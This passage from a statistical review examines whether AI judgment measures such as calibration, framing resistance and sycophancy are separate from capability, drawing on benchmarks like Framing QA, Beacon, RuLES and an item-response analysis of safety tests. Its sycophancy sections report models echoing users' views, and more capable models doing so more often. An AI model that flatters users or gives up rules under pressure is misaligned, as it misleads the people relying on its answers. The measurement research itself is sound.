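PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, a trade-press report, describes how scores in an earlier version of the study correlated with other benchmarks. Safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA Diamond and at 0.64 with rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Completeness, which measures whether a model recommended all the critical actions, correlated with none of the outside benchmarks.

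A correlation of 0.61 is substantial, although PPC Land presents the safety correlations as a sign that capability is a poor guide to safety. It leaves 63% of the variance unexplained, but some of that must be noise. However, these were the strongest of several correlations, and picking the strongest tends to overstate the relation. The estimates are also imprecise: if there were 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from about 0.32 to 0.80.

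The completeness result matters because omissions are the most common severe error. It may partly reflect how much detail a model gives doctors by default. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for complete recommendations, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse. If models differ mainly in how much detail they give by default, completeness is partly a propensity, and developers could change it without making their models more capable.

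## Resistance to framing and to user pressure

In the advice studies, every model answered the same wording of each question. But people word the same question in different ways and often reveal which answer they hope for. Ideally, neither the wording nor the user's hopes would change what a model recommends.

Framing changes only the wording of a question, while user pressure adds a social cue, such as an opinion, a hope or an objection. Two made-up pairs of prompts show the difference:

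| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 90% of patients survive this operation. Should I have it? | 10% of patients die in this operation. Should I have it? |
| User pressure | Is this business plan sound? | I wrote this business plan and I'm sure it will work. Is it sound? |

Researchers score resistance by giving a model the two prompts of a pair in separate conversations and checking whether the answer changes. In real tests, resistance to framing and resistance to user pressure are harder to separate. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) treats framing as a false assumption inside the question, and sycophancy as putting the user's approval before accuracy. But some of its questions have the form "This is not a consumer question, correct?", which changes the wording and also reveals what the user thinks.

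### Consistency and accuracy

Some studies score how often the answer stays the same, and others how often it is right despite a misleading prompt. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models answer 100 questions twice, first in a neutral wording and then with a hint at a wrong answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 80 | 38 |
| Right at first, wrong with the hint | 15 | 2 |
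| Same wrong answer both times | 5 | 60 |
| Accuracy with the hint | 80% | 38% |
| Consistency | 85% | 98% |

Model A knows more, so it gives more right answers even with the hint, but Model B is much harder to sway. Accuracy under a misleading hint mixes resistance with ability, much as a Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Accuracy measured this way would load on the general factor even if all models were equally easy to sway. Consistency avoids most of this problem and also works for questions with no right answer. But a model can be perfectly consistent by never changing its answer, so researchers also have to check that it updates on good evidence.

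### Larger models and reasoning models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases. In their example of a framing question, the model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second sounds better. A model's score is the share of its answers that don't show the bias.

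Larger models were less susceptible to framing, with smaller gains above about 32 billion parameters. The overall trend is fairly solid. Among the 25 open models in the results that have their size in their name and no reasoning mode, size has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the framing score (95% interval about 0.4 to 0.85). The levelling off is less certain because only five models with a stated size have more than 32 billion parameters, and only the Qwen2.5 family has models both at 32 billion (a framing score of 0.60) and above it (0.56 at 72 billion).

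The score also overstates how well weak models resist framing. Knipper and colleagues sorted answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and counted only the biased ones against a model, so a confused, unrelated reply counts as resistance. This may be why Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scores 0.49, higher than the 0.43 of the version with 12 billion. If so, the true relation with size is stronger than 0.68.

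Reasoning models did much better on framing than other models of the same size, but Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable gains on the other biases. Their data include six reasoning models that developers made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. This table compares each one with an ordinary model of the same family and size:

| Family and size | Framing: ordinary, reasoning | Average of the other seven biases: ordinary, reasoning |
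|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.42, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.62 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.37, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.60, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.75, 0.74 |

The average gain is 0.26 on framing and almost zero on the rest. This may be because resisting the framing in the surgeon question requires a model to turn a mortality rate into a success rate and compare two numbers, and working step by step helps with that. A framing score built from such questions partly measures arithmetic, so it should load on the general factor.

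### Gaps between wordings

The next two studies put each wording in a prompt of its own. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, looked at social stereotypes. A stereotype such as "men are more rational than women" can also take the form "women are more emotional than men", and a model may endorse one and reject the other. Their measure is:

framing gap = average bias under positive wordings − average bias under negative wordings

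On the BBQ questions whose passage doesn't give the answer, bias was on average twice as large when the question asked about a bad quality as when it asked about a good or neutral one.

The gap usually shrinks as models get larger. On questions about disability, it falls from 41 points in Llama with 3 billion parameters to 12 with 8 billion, and from 35 points in Qwen with 3 billion to 4 with 14 billion. But in Gemma 3 it rises from 6 points with 4 billion to 27 with 12 billion. The largest model in a family has a smaller gap than the smallest in 10 of 12 comparisons across the questions on disability, gender and race and a test of harmful requests.

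A small gap can have causes other than resistance to framing. The correct answer to these BBQ questions is "cannot tell", and a model that always gives it has no bias and therefore no gap. Part of the trend may be that larger models more often correctly answer that the passage leaves the question open. A small gap between averages can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gives a biased answer to ten questions only in the positive wording, and to ten others only in the negative wording, the two averages are equal even though twenty answers changed.

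Kim and colleagues used a measure that detects every change in a model's answers. They asked about each of 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics in many wordings. In one legal case, the model has to identify the legal issue when somebody wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed. Some questions name the right category ("courts") and others name a wrong one ("consumer"). The yes-or-no version also includes negated questions, which reverse the right answer. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions, each in a fresh conversation.

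These are the multiple-choice results. The middle columns cover the simplest wordings, which name an option without giving a reason for it. The last column counts a case only if the model answered every wording correctly.

| Model | Accuracy, right option named | Accuracy, wrong option named | Difference | Cases with every wording right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 | 1% |
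| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 41% | 43 | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 | 5% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 | 30% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% | 36 | 13% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 15 | 35% |

In every family, the larger model's answers depend less on which option the question names. The small models are highly accurate in the first column mostly because they tend to accept whatever option the question names. Larger models are less accurate there because they agree less automatically.

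On yes-or-no questions, each of the nine models got at least one wording of every case wrong. Kim and colleagues call this near-zero robustness. Accuracy on single questions was only moderate, though they describe it as strong. It averaged 52% to 61% on yes-or-no questions, where always answering "yes" would score 50%, and 48% to 60% on multiple choice.

The standard is also very strict. A yes-or-no case has 63 wordings on average. If a model answered 95% of wordings correctly and its errors were independent, it would answer every wording correctly in only 4% of cases. Errors cluster in the same cases, so perfect records are more common than this calculation implies, but a model with 60% accuracy is still very unlikely to achieve one. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also fails, so the measure combines consistency with accuracy.

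The three studies are therefore compatible. A typical rewording affects larger models less than smaller ones, whether measured by the surgeon question, the gap in bias or the difference in the table above. But even a model that few rewordings affect will usually fail on at least one of several dozen. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report from the same nine models that resistance to framing follows size closely or that all models fail alike. In a factor analysis, the difference between wordings would probably load heavily on the general factor, but the yes-or-no score could not load on any factor because every model scores zero, which leaves no variance.

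Resistance to this kind of bias goes with ability across models, but in at least one model it could be increased while ability stayed about the same. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues suppressed patterns in the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B that were associated with biases such as relying on an irrelevant number. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks hardly changed, while Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the intervention targeted biases of judgment.

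### Seeing one wording or both

Psychologists have found that the relation between framing effects and cognitive ability in people depends on the design of the experiment. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1981 problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other describes the same options in terms of deaths, as a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Most people choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

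Stanovich and West discuss both designs in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). When the same person answers both versions, people with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, are somewhat less likely to switch choices. When each person sees only one version, the framing effect is about as large among high scorers as among low scorers. They argue that seeing both versions alerts people to the need for consistency. Ability then helps them recognise that the options are the same, but it helps much less when they have no reason to look for another wording.

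The surgeon question resembles the first design, or an easier form of it, because both wordings appear in one prompt. The tests by Kim and colleagues and Lim and colleagues resemble the second. In these tests, the researcher compares two answers from the same model, but the model answers each prompt without access to the other, like a person who sees only one version.

Larger models do better in all three tests, whereas the human results would predict a clear benefit only on the surgeon question. One likely reason is that the questions in the other two tests have right answers. A model that can work out that a case belongs in the "courts" category has grounds for rejecting a misleading question. In the disease problem, neither choice is wrong, and the only error is switching between them. Another reason is the range of ability. Stanovich and West studied university students, who differ far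 less from one another than models with 3.8 and 70 billion parameters do, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. A closer test of the human result would use questions of preference, one wording per conversation, and models of similar ability.

Lim and colleagues also tried something like switching from the second design to the first, by having models consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their first reply. On BBQ, this cut the framing gap by 92% on average. But it also cut overall bias by 93%, so much of the improvement may come from the fairness guidelines rather than from comparing the two wordings.

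### Sycophancy and capability

For user pressure, there is a direct correlation with a capability score. Ren and colleagues, whose method an earlier section describes, included a sycophancy test that Perez and colleagues had built from questions written by language models. In the test, a user gives some personal background and then asks a question on which such a person would probably hold a particular view. A model scores higher on the test if it does not simply repeat that view.

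More capable models were more sycophantic. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was -0.668 in 26 chat models (95% interval about -0.84 to -0.37) and -0.656 in 27 base models.

Ren and colleagues describe this correlation as low, as they do for MACHIAVELLI, but their cutoff counts every negative value as low, however strong, so the label does not imply independence from capability. The capability score predicts a model's rank on sycophancy slightly better than it predicts the model's rank in Chatbot Arena, where the correlation is 0.621. In a factor analysis, resistance to this kind of pressure would have a strong negative loading.

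Ability may explain part of the relation, because a model can echo a user's view only if it can infer that view from the background. A weak model that misses the clues will look independent. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but base models have not had that training and show almost the same correlation. Post-training may therefore affect sycophancy, but it cannot be the only reason more capable models scored worse.

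The same study found a different result for another kind of user pressure. The RuLES test gives a model rules to follow, and in the hardest part the user tries to get around them, for example by offering a misleading interpretation of a rule. Success on that part correlates at only 0.16 with capability in chat models, with an interval from about -0.25 to 0.52. Agreeing with a user's politics and letting a user talk the model out of following a rule are evidently different behaviours, and combining them in a single score for "resistance to user pressure" would hide the difference.

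### What Beacon measures

Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tested 12 models on 75 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager asks whether to give a positive review to a colleague who did poor work while going through a divorce. The model chooses between two prewritten replies. One praises the manager's empathy and recommends the positive review. The other recommends giving an honest review and offering support separately.

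Pandey and colleagues conclude that sycophancy consists of several sub-biases, such as a preference for emotional reassurance or for a smoother tone, and that each grows with model capacity. Their results don't show this:

| Model | Chose the principled reply |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o | 93% each |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% |
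| Mistral 7B, Command R+ | 87% each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 | 0% each |

The two smallest models do worse than most of the larger ones. The lowest scores mainly reflect formatting failures, because the test counts any reply other than a single letter as wrong. The other models differ by only a handful of items. Mixtral made three errors and Llama made nine, which is too small a difference to establish a trend in either direction. There is even less evidence on sub-biases, since Mixtral's 67% rate for tone is just two of its three errors.

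Beacon also measures something different from the older test. The model is told to value critical reasoning above agreeableness and picks the better of two replies. It could recognise the principled reply and still flatter a user when writing its own. Like the ETHICS benchmark, Beacon mostly tests knowledge, so a positive correlation with capability would not contradict the negative one from 2024.

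Scores on Beacon also depend on the instructions. Pandey and colleagues added a preamble to each model's prompt to counter the errors that model had made. Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 93% to 61% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 88% to 79%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 93%.

### Whether later training has changed the relation

The correlation of -0.668 was measured on open models from 2024 or earlier, and training since then could have weakened it. Huang and colleagues cite work in which training on synthetic data reduced sycophancy. As with WMDP, the correlation could even reverse in newer models if the developers of the most capable ones do the most training of this kind.

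The newer results from earlier sections are indirect and mixed. Models trained with more compute were less honest under pressure in the MASK benchmark, and Desai and colleagues found that a varied group of tests that includes sycophancy correlates negatively with ability. But in Kumar and colleagues' advice study, GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every item except aiming to please. None of these results correlates sycophancy alone with a capability score in models from 2026, so they don't show whether the most capable models are still the most sycophantic.

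## Whether the judgment measures correlate with one another

If judgment is a separate dimension from capability, models that are better calibrated than their capability predicts should also tend to be better than predicted at admitting ignorance, giving advice and resisting pressure. Testing this requires scores for the same models on all four kinds of judgment measure and on a set of ability tests. No published study seems to have collected these scores.

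In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured both calibration error and sycophancy in chat models, but they correlated calibration only with accuracy on MMLU and sycophancy only with capability. They don't report how the two measures correlate with each other. If ability is all that the measures share, the correlation between good calibration and resistance to sycophancy should be about the product of their correlations with ability, 0.20 × -0.67 = -0.13. A clearly positive correlation would suggest a second dimension.

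The nearest evidence comes from studies that correlate several measures of similar behaviour.

### Two measures of giving way to a user

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports correlations among seven metrics of how models respond to a user's opinion. Two of them, the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, apply to questions that a model answered correctly before it saw the opinion. These two rates correlate at 0.51 across models, and their relation to accuracy appears to explain this without a separate shared tendency to give way. Accuracy correlates at -0.73 with the sycophancy rate and at -0.80 with the regression rate. By the product rule, accuracy alone predicts a correlation of 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.58 between the two rates, which leaves a residual of -0.07.

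This is only a rough version of the test, because accuracy on one set of questions is a poor substitute for the general factor. The accuracy score also comes from the same experiment as the two rates, so controlling for it may also remove some real resistance to pressure.

The correlations also have to be across models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead compared six languages within each model and found that models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages in which they were more accurate, the opposite of the relationship across models. A further pooled analysis gave only limited support for this pattern, and even a well-supported correlation across languages would not show whether more accurate models are more sycophantic.

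### Eight safety benchmarks

The largest factor analysis of how models behave, as opposed to what they can do, covers safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with about 5,000 usable questions. They analysed the answers in two stages. In the first, they took each benchmark separately and estimated every model's position on it with a formula from item response theory, a method for scoring exams:

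P(rewarded answer) = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's position, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%, so a model whose position equals the question's difficulty gives the rewarded answer half the time.

The second stage is an ordinary factor analysis of these positions, for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three and allowed them to correlate:

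| Name of the factor | Benchmarks | Method of marking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of text strings |

Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but appears unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

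The factor names make this result look clearer than it is. The truthfulness factor combines one truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA, with one refusal benchmark, Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. TruthfulQA also correlates at -0.56 with AHB, one of the benchmarks behind the refusal strictness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise the loadings, and they regard "at least two" dimensions as the robust conclusion.

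The two-stage method assumes that each question measures only one thing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped this assumption and analysed all the questions together, one dimension again fit much worse than two. TruthfulQA is also noisy. When they put the same questions to the same models again, the mark changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Much of this noise should average out over TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

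The lack of capability tests in the table is a bigger problem for the question of judgment, because without them nobody can remove the general factor. Apparent truthfulness could be partly capability, since TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability in the 2024 data, weakly or strongly depending on how the answers were marked. The benchmarks also don't cover calibration, advice or user pressure.

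The study does show one problem that also applies to judgment measures, which is that scoring tests in opposite directions can hide how strongly they are related. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models do badly on it. The average pairwise correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is -0.18 with the original scores and 0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed. Similarly, if a "humility score" averaged a test that rewards abstention with one that penalises needless abstention, the two could cancel out.

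Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, carried out the step missing from the safety study, but with ability questions. They fitted one general factor to the answers of 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, then examined the correlations that remained between questions. These residual correlations were about the same within subjects as between subjects, differing by only 0.016 standard deviations. In simulations with 29 models, the method detected clearly distinct abilities but could miss small differences. The equivalent for judgment would be to check whether judgment measures have higher residual correlations with one another than with ability tests.

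### What a study of creativity did

Research on creativity has come closer to the test that judgment needs. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, gave 83 models 67 text datasets in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and mathematics, stories, figurative language and humour. They averaged each model's standardised scores within each domain and analysed the resulting table of 83 rows and six columns. Parallel analysis supported one factor, with loadings from 0.87 to 0.94. They then repeated the analysis under several conditions:

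| Analysis | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| All six domains | 81.5% |
| After removing scores on a reasoning test | 76.8% |
| Only datasets marked by a formula (five domains) | 73.6% |
| Only datasets marked by language models (five domains) | 85.5% |
| Without the story domain | 81.4% |
| Random sets of 60 models | About 82% |

Comparing scoring methods would be just as useful for studying judgment. A single factor appears even among datasets scored by formula, so it can't come only from the biases of language models acting as judges. A stricter comparison would correlate formula-based scores in one domain with judge-based scores in another.

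The reasoning test consists of letter-string puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule and apply it to a scrambled alphabet. Controlling for puzzle scores lowers the first factor's share of the variance from 81.5% to 76.8%. Beaty and colleagues conclude from this small drop that creativity is not just reasoning, but the drop would be small in any case. The 81.5% is the first eigenvalue, 4.89, divided by six, and the other five eigenvalues add up to 1.11. Puzzle scores correlate at 0.53 with the overall creativity score, so controlling for them removes about 0.53² = 28% of the 4.89, leaving 3.52. The new share is then 3.52 / (3.52 + 1.11) = 76%, very close to the reported 76.8%.

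The share therefore shows how consistent the remaining scores are, but not how much of the original variance remains. The same calculation gives rough predictions for other controls, if each is about equally related to all six domains:

| Measure removed | Correlation with creativity score | Variance removed from first component | Predicted share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-string puzzles | 0.53 | 28% | 76% |
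| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0.67 | 45% | 71% |
| A hypothetical near-duplicate | 0.90 | 81% | 46% |

Even a control that removed four-fifths of the factor's variance would leave a first component with nearly half of what remained.

Controlling for one reasoning test also does not remove the general factor. If creativity scores reflected only the general factor and noise, and the puzzles loaded at 0.54 on that factor, the correlation of 0.53 and the drop to about 76% would be the same, even though there would be no separate creativity. Removing the general factor requires many ability tests and a correction for their noise.

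Creativity's rank correlation of 0.77 with the Intelligence Index across 74 models is better evidence that creativity is partly separate from general capability. Both scores are broad averages, so they should correlate at around 0.9 or higher if creativity scores reflected only the general factor. Some of the gap may come from test settings, because Beaty and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off by default. They chose not to use the index as their main control because it mixes reasoning with knowledge, but a broad mixture is the right control for separating judgment from general capability.

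The creativity factor may also reflect a good deal of ordinary competence, since most of the datasets are scored with formulas such as exact match. In a smaller test with five tasks, Beaty and colleagues scored only novelty and diversity and corrected for length. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.64 for language models, which implies an average correlation of about 0.26 between tasks, compared with 0.78 between the six domains. Part of the difference is expected, because single tasks are noisier than averages over many datasets. Still, judgment tests scored partly on accuracy could produce a strong shared factor in the same way.

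Beaty and colleagues also tried changing creativity directly. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores on the smaller test by 1.40 standard deviations of the change, while turning on reasoning in ten models raised them by 0.34. The "be creative" instruction had an obvious advantage because it named the quality being scored.

### Metacognition as a demand of the question

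*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Three of the scales are metacognitive: identifying relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, and "Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns", which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale.

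The ability score on the third metacognitive scale does not depend on the models' confidence, so it does not measure calibration, although the scale sounds as if it does. A model scores high by answering demanding questions correctly, even if it is just as confident in its wrong answers. The 15 models also differed little on this scale, which leaves little variance to correlate with other measures. They differed more on identifying relevant information, where reasoning models did clearly better.

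Zhou and colleagues report mostly low or moderate correlations between scales, though the metacognitive scales correlate strongly with one for learning and abstraction. These correlations were calculated across questions rather than across models, so they don't show whether a model that is strong on one scale is also strong on another. Similarly, exam questions that need algebra may also tend to need careful reading, but that doesn't show whether students who are good at algebra are good readers.

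Correlating the models' abilities instead would raise another problem, because the correlations would be partly due to shared answers. A question rated 4 for both metacognition and abstraction, with no higher demand, counts towards both abilities. There are also more abilities than models, and a later post, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, extends the profiles to only 21 models. Zhou and colleagues avoid factor analysis so that a model's profile doesn't change when other models are added to the sample. They describe their work as "purely focused on capabilities" in the supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*.

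*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) classifies metacognition as a general capacity that many kinds of task draw on, not as part of any one family of abilities. This is a reasonable way to classify tasks, but it does not show whether models that judge themselves well also have other habits of judgment in common.

### One dimension, separate propensities or developer styles

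Judgment measures could share one dimension, reflect several unrelated propensities, or follow styles that differ between developers. These possibilities predict different residual correlations:

| Explanation | Two tests of the same kind | Tests of different kinds, all models | Tests of different kinds, one developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment dimension | Positive | Positive | Positive |
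| Unrelated propensities | Positive | About zero | About zero |
| Developer styles | Positive | Often positive | About zero |

There is little evidence that the judgment measures share a single underlying dimension. Models' thresholds for expressing confidence are fairly stable across benchmarks, but that is only one kind of judgment. No comparable evidence links calibration to advice quality or resistance to pressure.

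Several results are more consistent with these propensities being unrelated. Refusal strictness and truthfulness hardly correlate in the safety data, two metrics of giving way to a user have only accuracy in common, and Cacioli's two measures of self-monitoring correlate at only 0.17. There is also a conceptual reason to expect calibration and humility to vary independently. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model can have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still state everything in the same assured tone. Training could correct the tone without changing the probabilities, or the reverse.

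But noisy tests also produce near-zero correlations, and none of these results comes from a table with good measures of both capability and judgment. They show no sign of a strong judgment dimension where one might have expected hints of it, but a modest one could still exist.

Differences in style between developers could easily look like a judgment dimension, as an earlier section explained. If the developer accounts for 40% of the variance left after controlling for capability in each of calibration and resistance to pressure, the residual correlation between them could reach 0.40 for this reason alone. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component shows that developers can leave a visible pattern in ability scores, and there is more reason to expect such a pattern in behaviour that post-training shapes directly.

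The safety data contain a hint of such styles. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 whose positions were too close for a 40-question test to separate on any of the eight benchmarks. In 24 of these pairs (59%), both models came from the same developer, compared with about 7% of all possible pairs in the full list of 192 models. Some of the 24 are successive versions or different sizes of one model, so their similarity is unsurprising, but it means that a sample with 36 versions of Qwen contains far fewer than 36 independent observations of how a model can behave.

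Fonseca Rivera and colleagues publish their response data, so other researchers could add capability scores for the same models and repeat the analysis separately on each larger developer's models. That would show whether the safety factors reflect more than company style. A similar analysis of judgment would first require testing those models on calibration, advice and resistance to pressure.

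## How few, related models and unreliable measures distort a loading

Even if every judgment measure were available for the same models, estimating a loading would require enough models that differ from one another and tests that give similar results when repeated. The published studies fall short on at least one of these points. A small sample can make a loading too high or too low. Noisy judgment tests usually lower it, which makes judgment look separate from capability. Including a very wide range of models or filling in missing scores usually raises it.

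### Margins of error with few models

The usual 95% interval for a correlation *r* relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

With *n* independent models, *z* has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both limits back into correlations. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between calibration error and accuracy across 26 chat models. Its *z* is 0.203, with limits of -0.206 and 0.611, which convert to -0.20 and 0.55. Their correlation of -0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy has an interval from -0.84 to -0.38. A sample of 26 is therefore large enough to detect a strong correlation but too small to distinguish a weak one from zero. For rank correlations, the true intervals are slightly wider.

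The same formula gives the chance that a study finds a significant correlation when there really is one, which statisticians call power:

| True correlation | Power with 20 models | Independent models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13% | about 194 |
| 0.30 | 25% | about 85 |
| 0.50 | 62% | about 29 |
| 0.70 | 95% | about 14 |

Cacioli reports the 25% and 62% figures for his study of self-monitoring and accepts that his correlation of 0.17 doesn't establish independence. If the true correlation were 0.30, three out of four studies of that size would find no significant correlation, and a reader could easily conclude from any of those three that the two measures are unrelated.

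Small samples can also inflate published correlations. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.30 and researchers publish only significant results, every positive correlation they publish will be at least 0.44.

Looking for a separate judgment dimension requires at least as many models, because it also involves testing a correlation. If calibration and resistance to pressure correlated at 0.20 after the general factor was removed, a study would need nearly 200 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

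Principal component analysis also finds a sizeable first component in noise when the sample is small. Five unrelated benchmarks should each account for 20% of the variance. Yet when Krakauer shuffled the scores of his 19 models, the first component accounted for at least 41% of the variance in one shuffled table in twenty. With six benchmarks and nine models, the corresponding figure was nearly half.

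Krakauer's analysis of four models released from September 2024 on is an extreme case. The first component's share of the variance falls to 64%, and he reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88, which he reads as a hint of a new reasoning dimension. He acknowledges that four models can't confirm it. Four rows of random numbers would give similar results, with the first component typically taking about 60% of the variance and the second eigenvalue usually above 1. This is because four models leave at most three eigenvalues above zero, and on four benchmarks these must add up to 4, so they average 1.33. The reported 1.88 is also too high, since a first component with 64% of the variance leaves only 1.44 for all the other eigenvalues combined.

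A single model can also shift the loadings. Krakauer describes a "Great Rotation" of the general factor, in which the first component turns by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 enters the sample. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models turns the component by 5.6 degrees, compared with 1.9 for the average model. A turn of 6.4 degrees can change one benchmark's weight by at most about 0.1, or about 0.2 on the scale of loadings. That hardly matters for a benchmark that loads at 0.95, but it could make a judgment measure seem to load at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

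Choosing the best questions using a small sample of models has a similar effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions that separated the models most sharply in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical constraints that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Researchers who shorten a judgment test by keeping the questions that work best should therefore check those questions on other models.

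### Why related models count for less

All the intervals above assume that the models are independent. Krakauer points out that they are not, since developers build each language model to improve on earlier ones and train them on overlapping text from the internet. Many open models are also fine-tuned copies, made by training an existing model a little further. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used have only 64 distinct architectures.

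How much this matters depends on how similar the models in a family are on both measures. Let *A* be the share of the variance in capability that lies between families, and *B* the same share for the judgment measure. If there are *m* models in each family and the two measures are really unrelated, then approximately:

effective number of models = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *A* × *B*)

For 40 models in eight families of five, with *A* = 0.6 and *B* = 0.4, the effective sample size is 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 20 independent models. If family determined both scores completely, it would be eight.

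In Kearns's data, the weakest correlation between two tasks is 0.11, and he notes that even this is significant because the sample is so large. If architecture accounts for half the variance on both tasks, his 4,395 models carry only as much information as about 245 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.11 runs from -0.02 to 0.23. The strong correlations in his table would still be well above zero after this correction, but a weak loading for a judgment measure might be indistinguishable from zero.

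Removing near-copies helps only partly. Ilić and Gignac first used a clustering program to discard groups of slight variations. For their smallest sample, they then treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by no more than about 20 characters. But two people can fine-tune the same model and give the results different names. The median size in the final sample is 7.24 billion parameters, the same as Mistral 7B, which is often fine-tuned, so many of the 591 models may be derived from it. The larger samples gave similar results, which suggests that copies didn't create the general factor. But all the samples may contain related models, so this similarity can't show how wide the intervals should be.

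Sometimes two entries are the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 model services again and compared the new answers with the old ones. The answers from two entries with different names differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of questions, slightly less often than either entry's answers changed on a second run, so both names probably refer to the same parameters.

Resampling by family gives a more accurate interval. The analyst draws whole families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and keeps every model in each family drawn. The analyst then computes the correlation, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. With only six or seven developers, even this interval will often be too narrow. Recomputing the correlation with one family left out at a time then helps show whether it depends on any single family.

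### Trends within and between families

A pooled correlation mixes two relations that can differ completely. With *A* and *B* as before:

pooled correlation = √(*A* × *B*) × correlation between family averages + √((1 − *A*) × (1 − *B*)) × correlation within families

In the earlier made-up example of two families' resistance to user pressure, *A* is 0.77, *B* is 1 and the family averages correlate perfectly. The pooled correlation is therefore √0.77 = 0.88, all of it from the first term.

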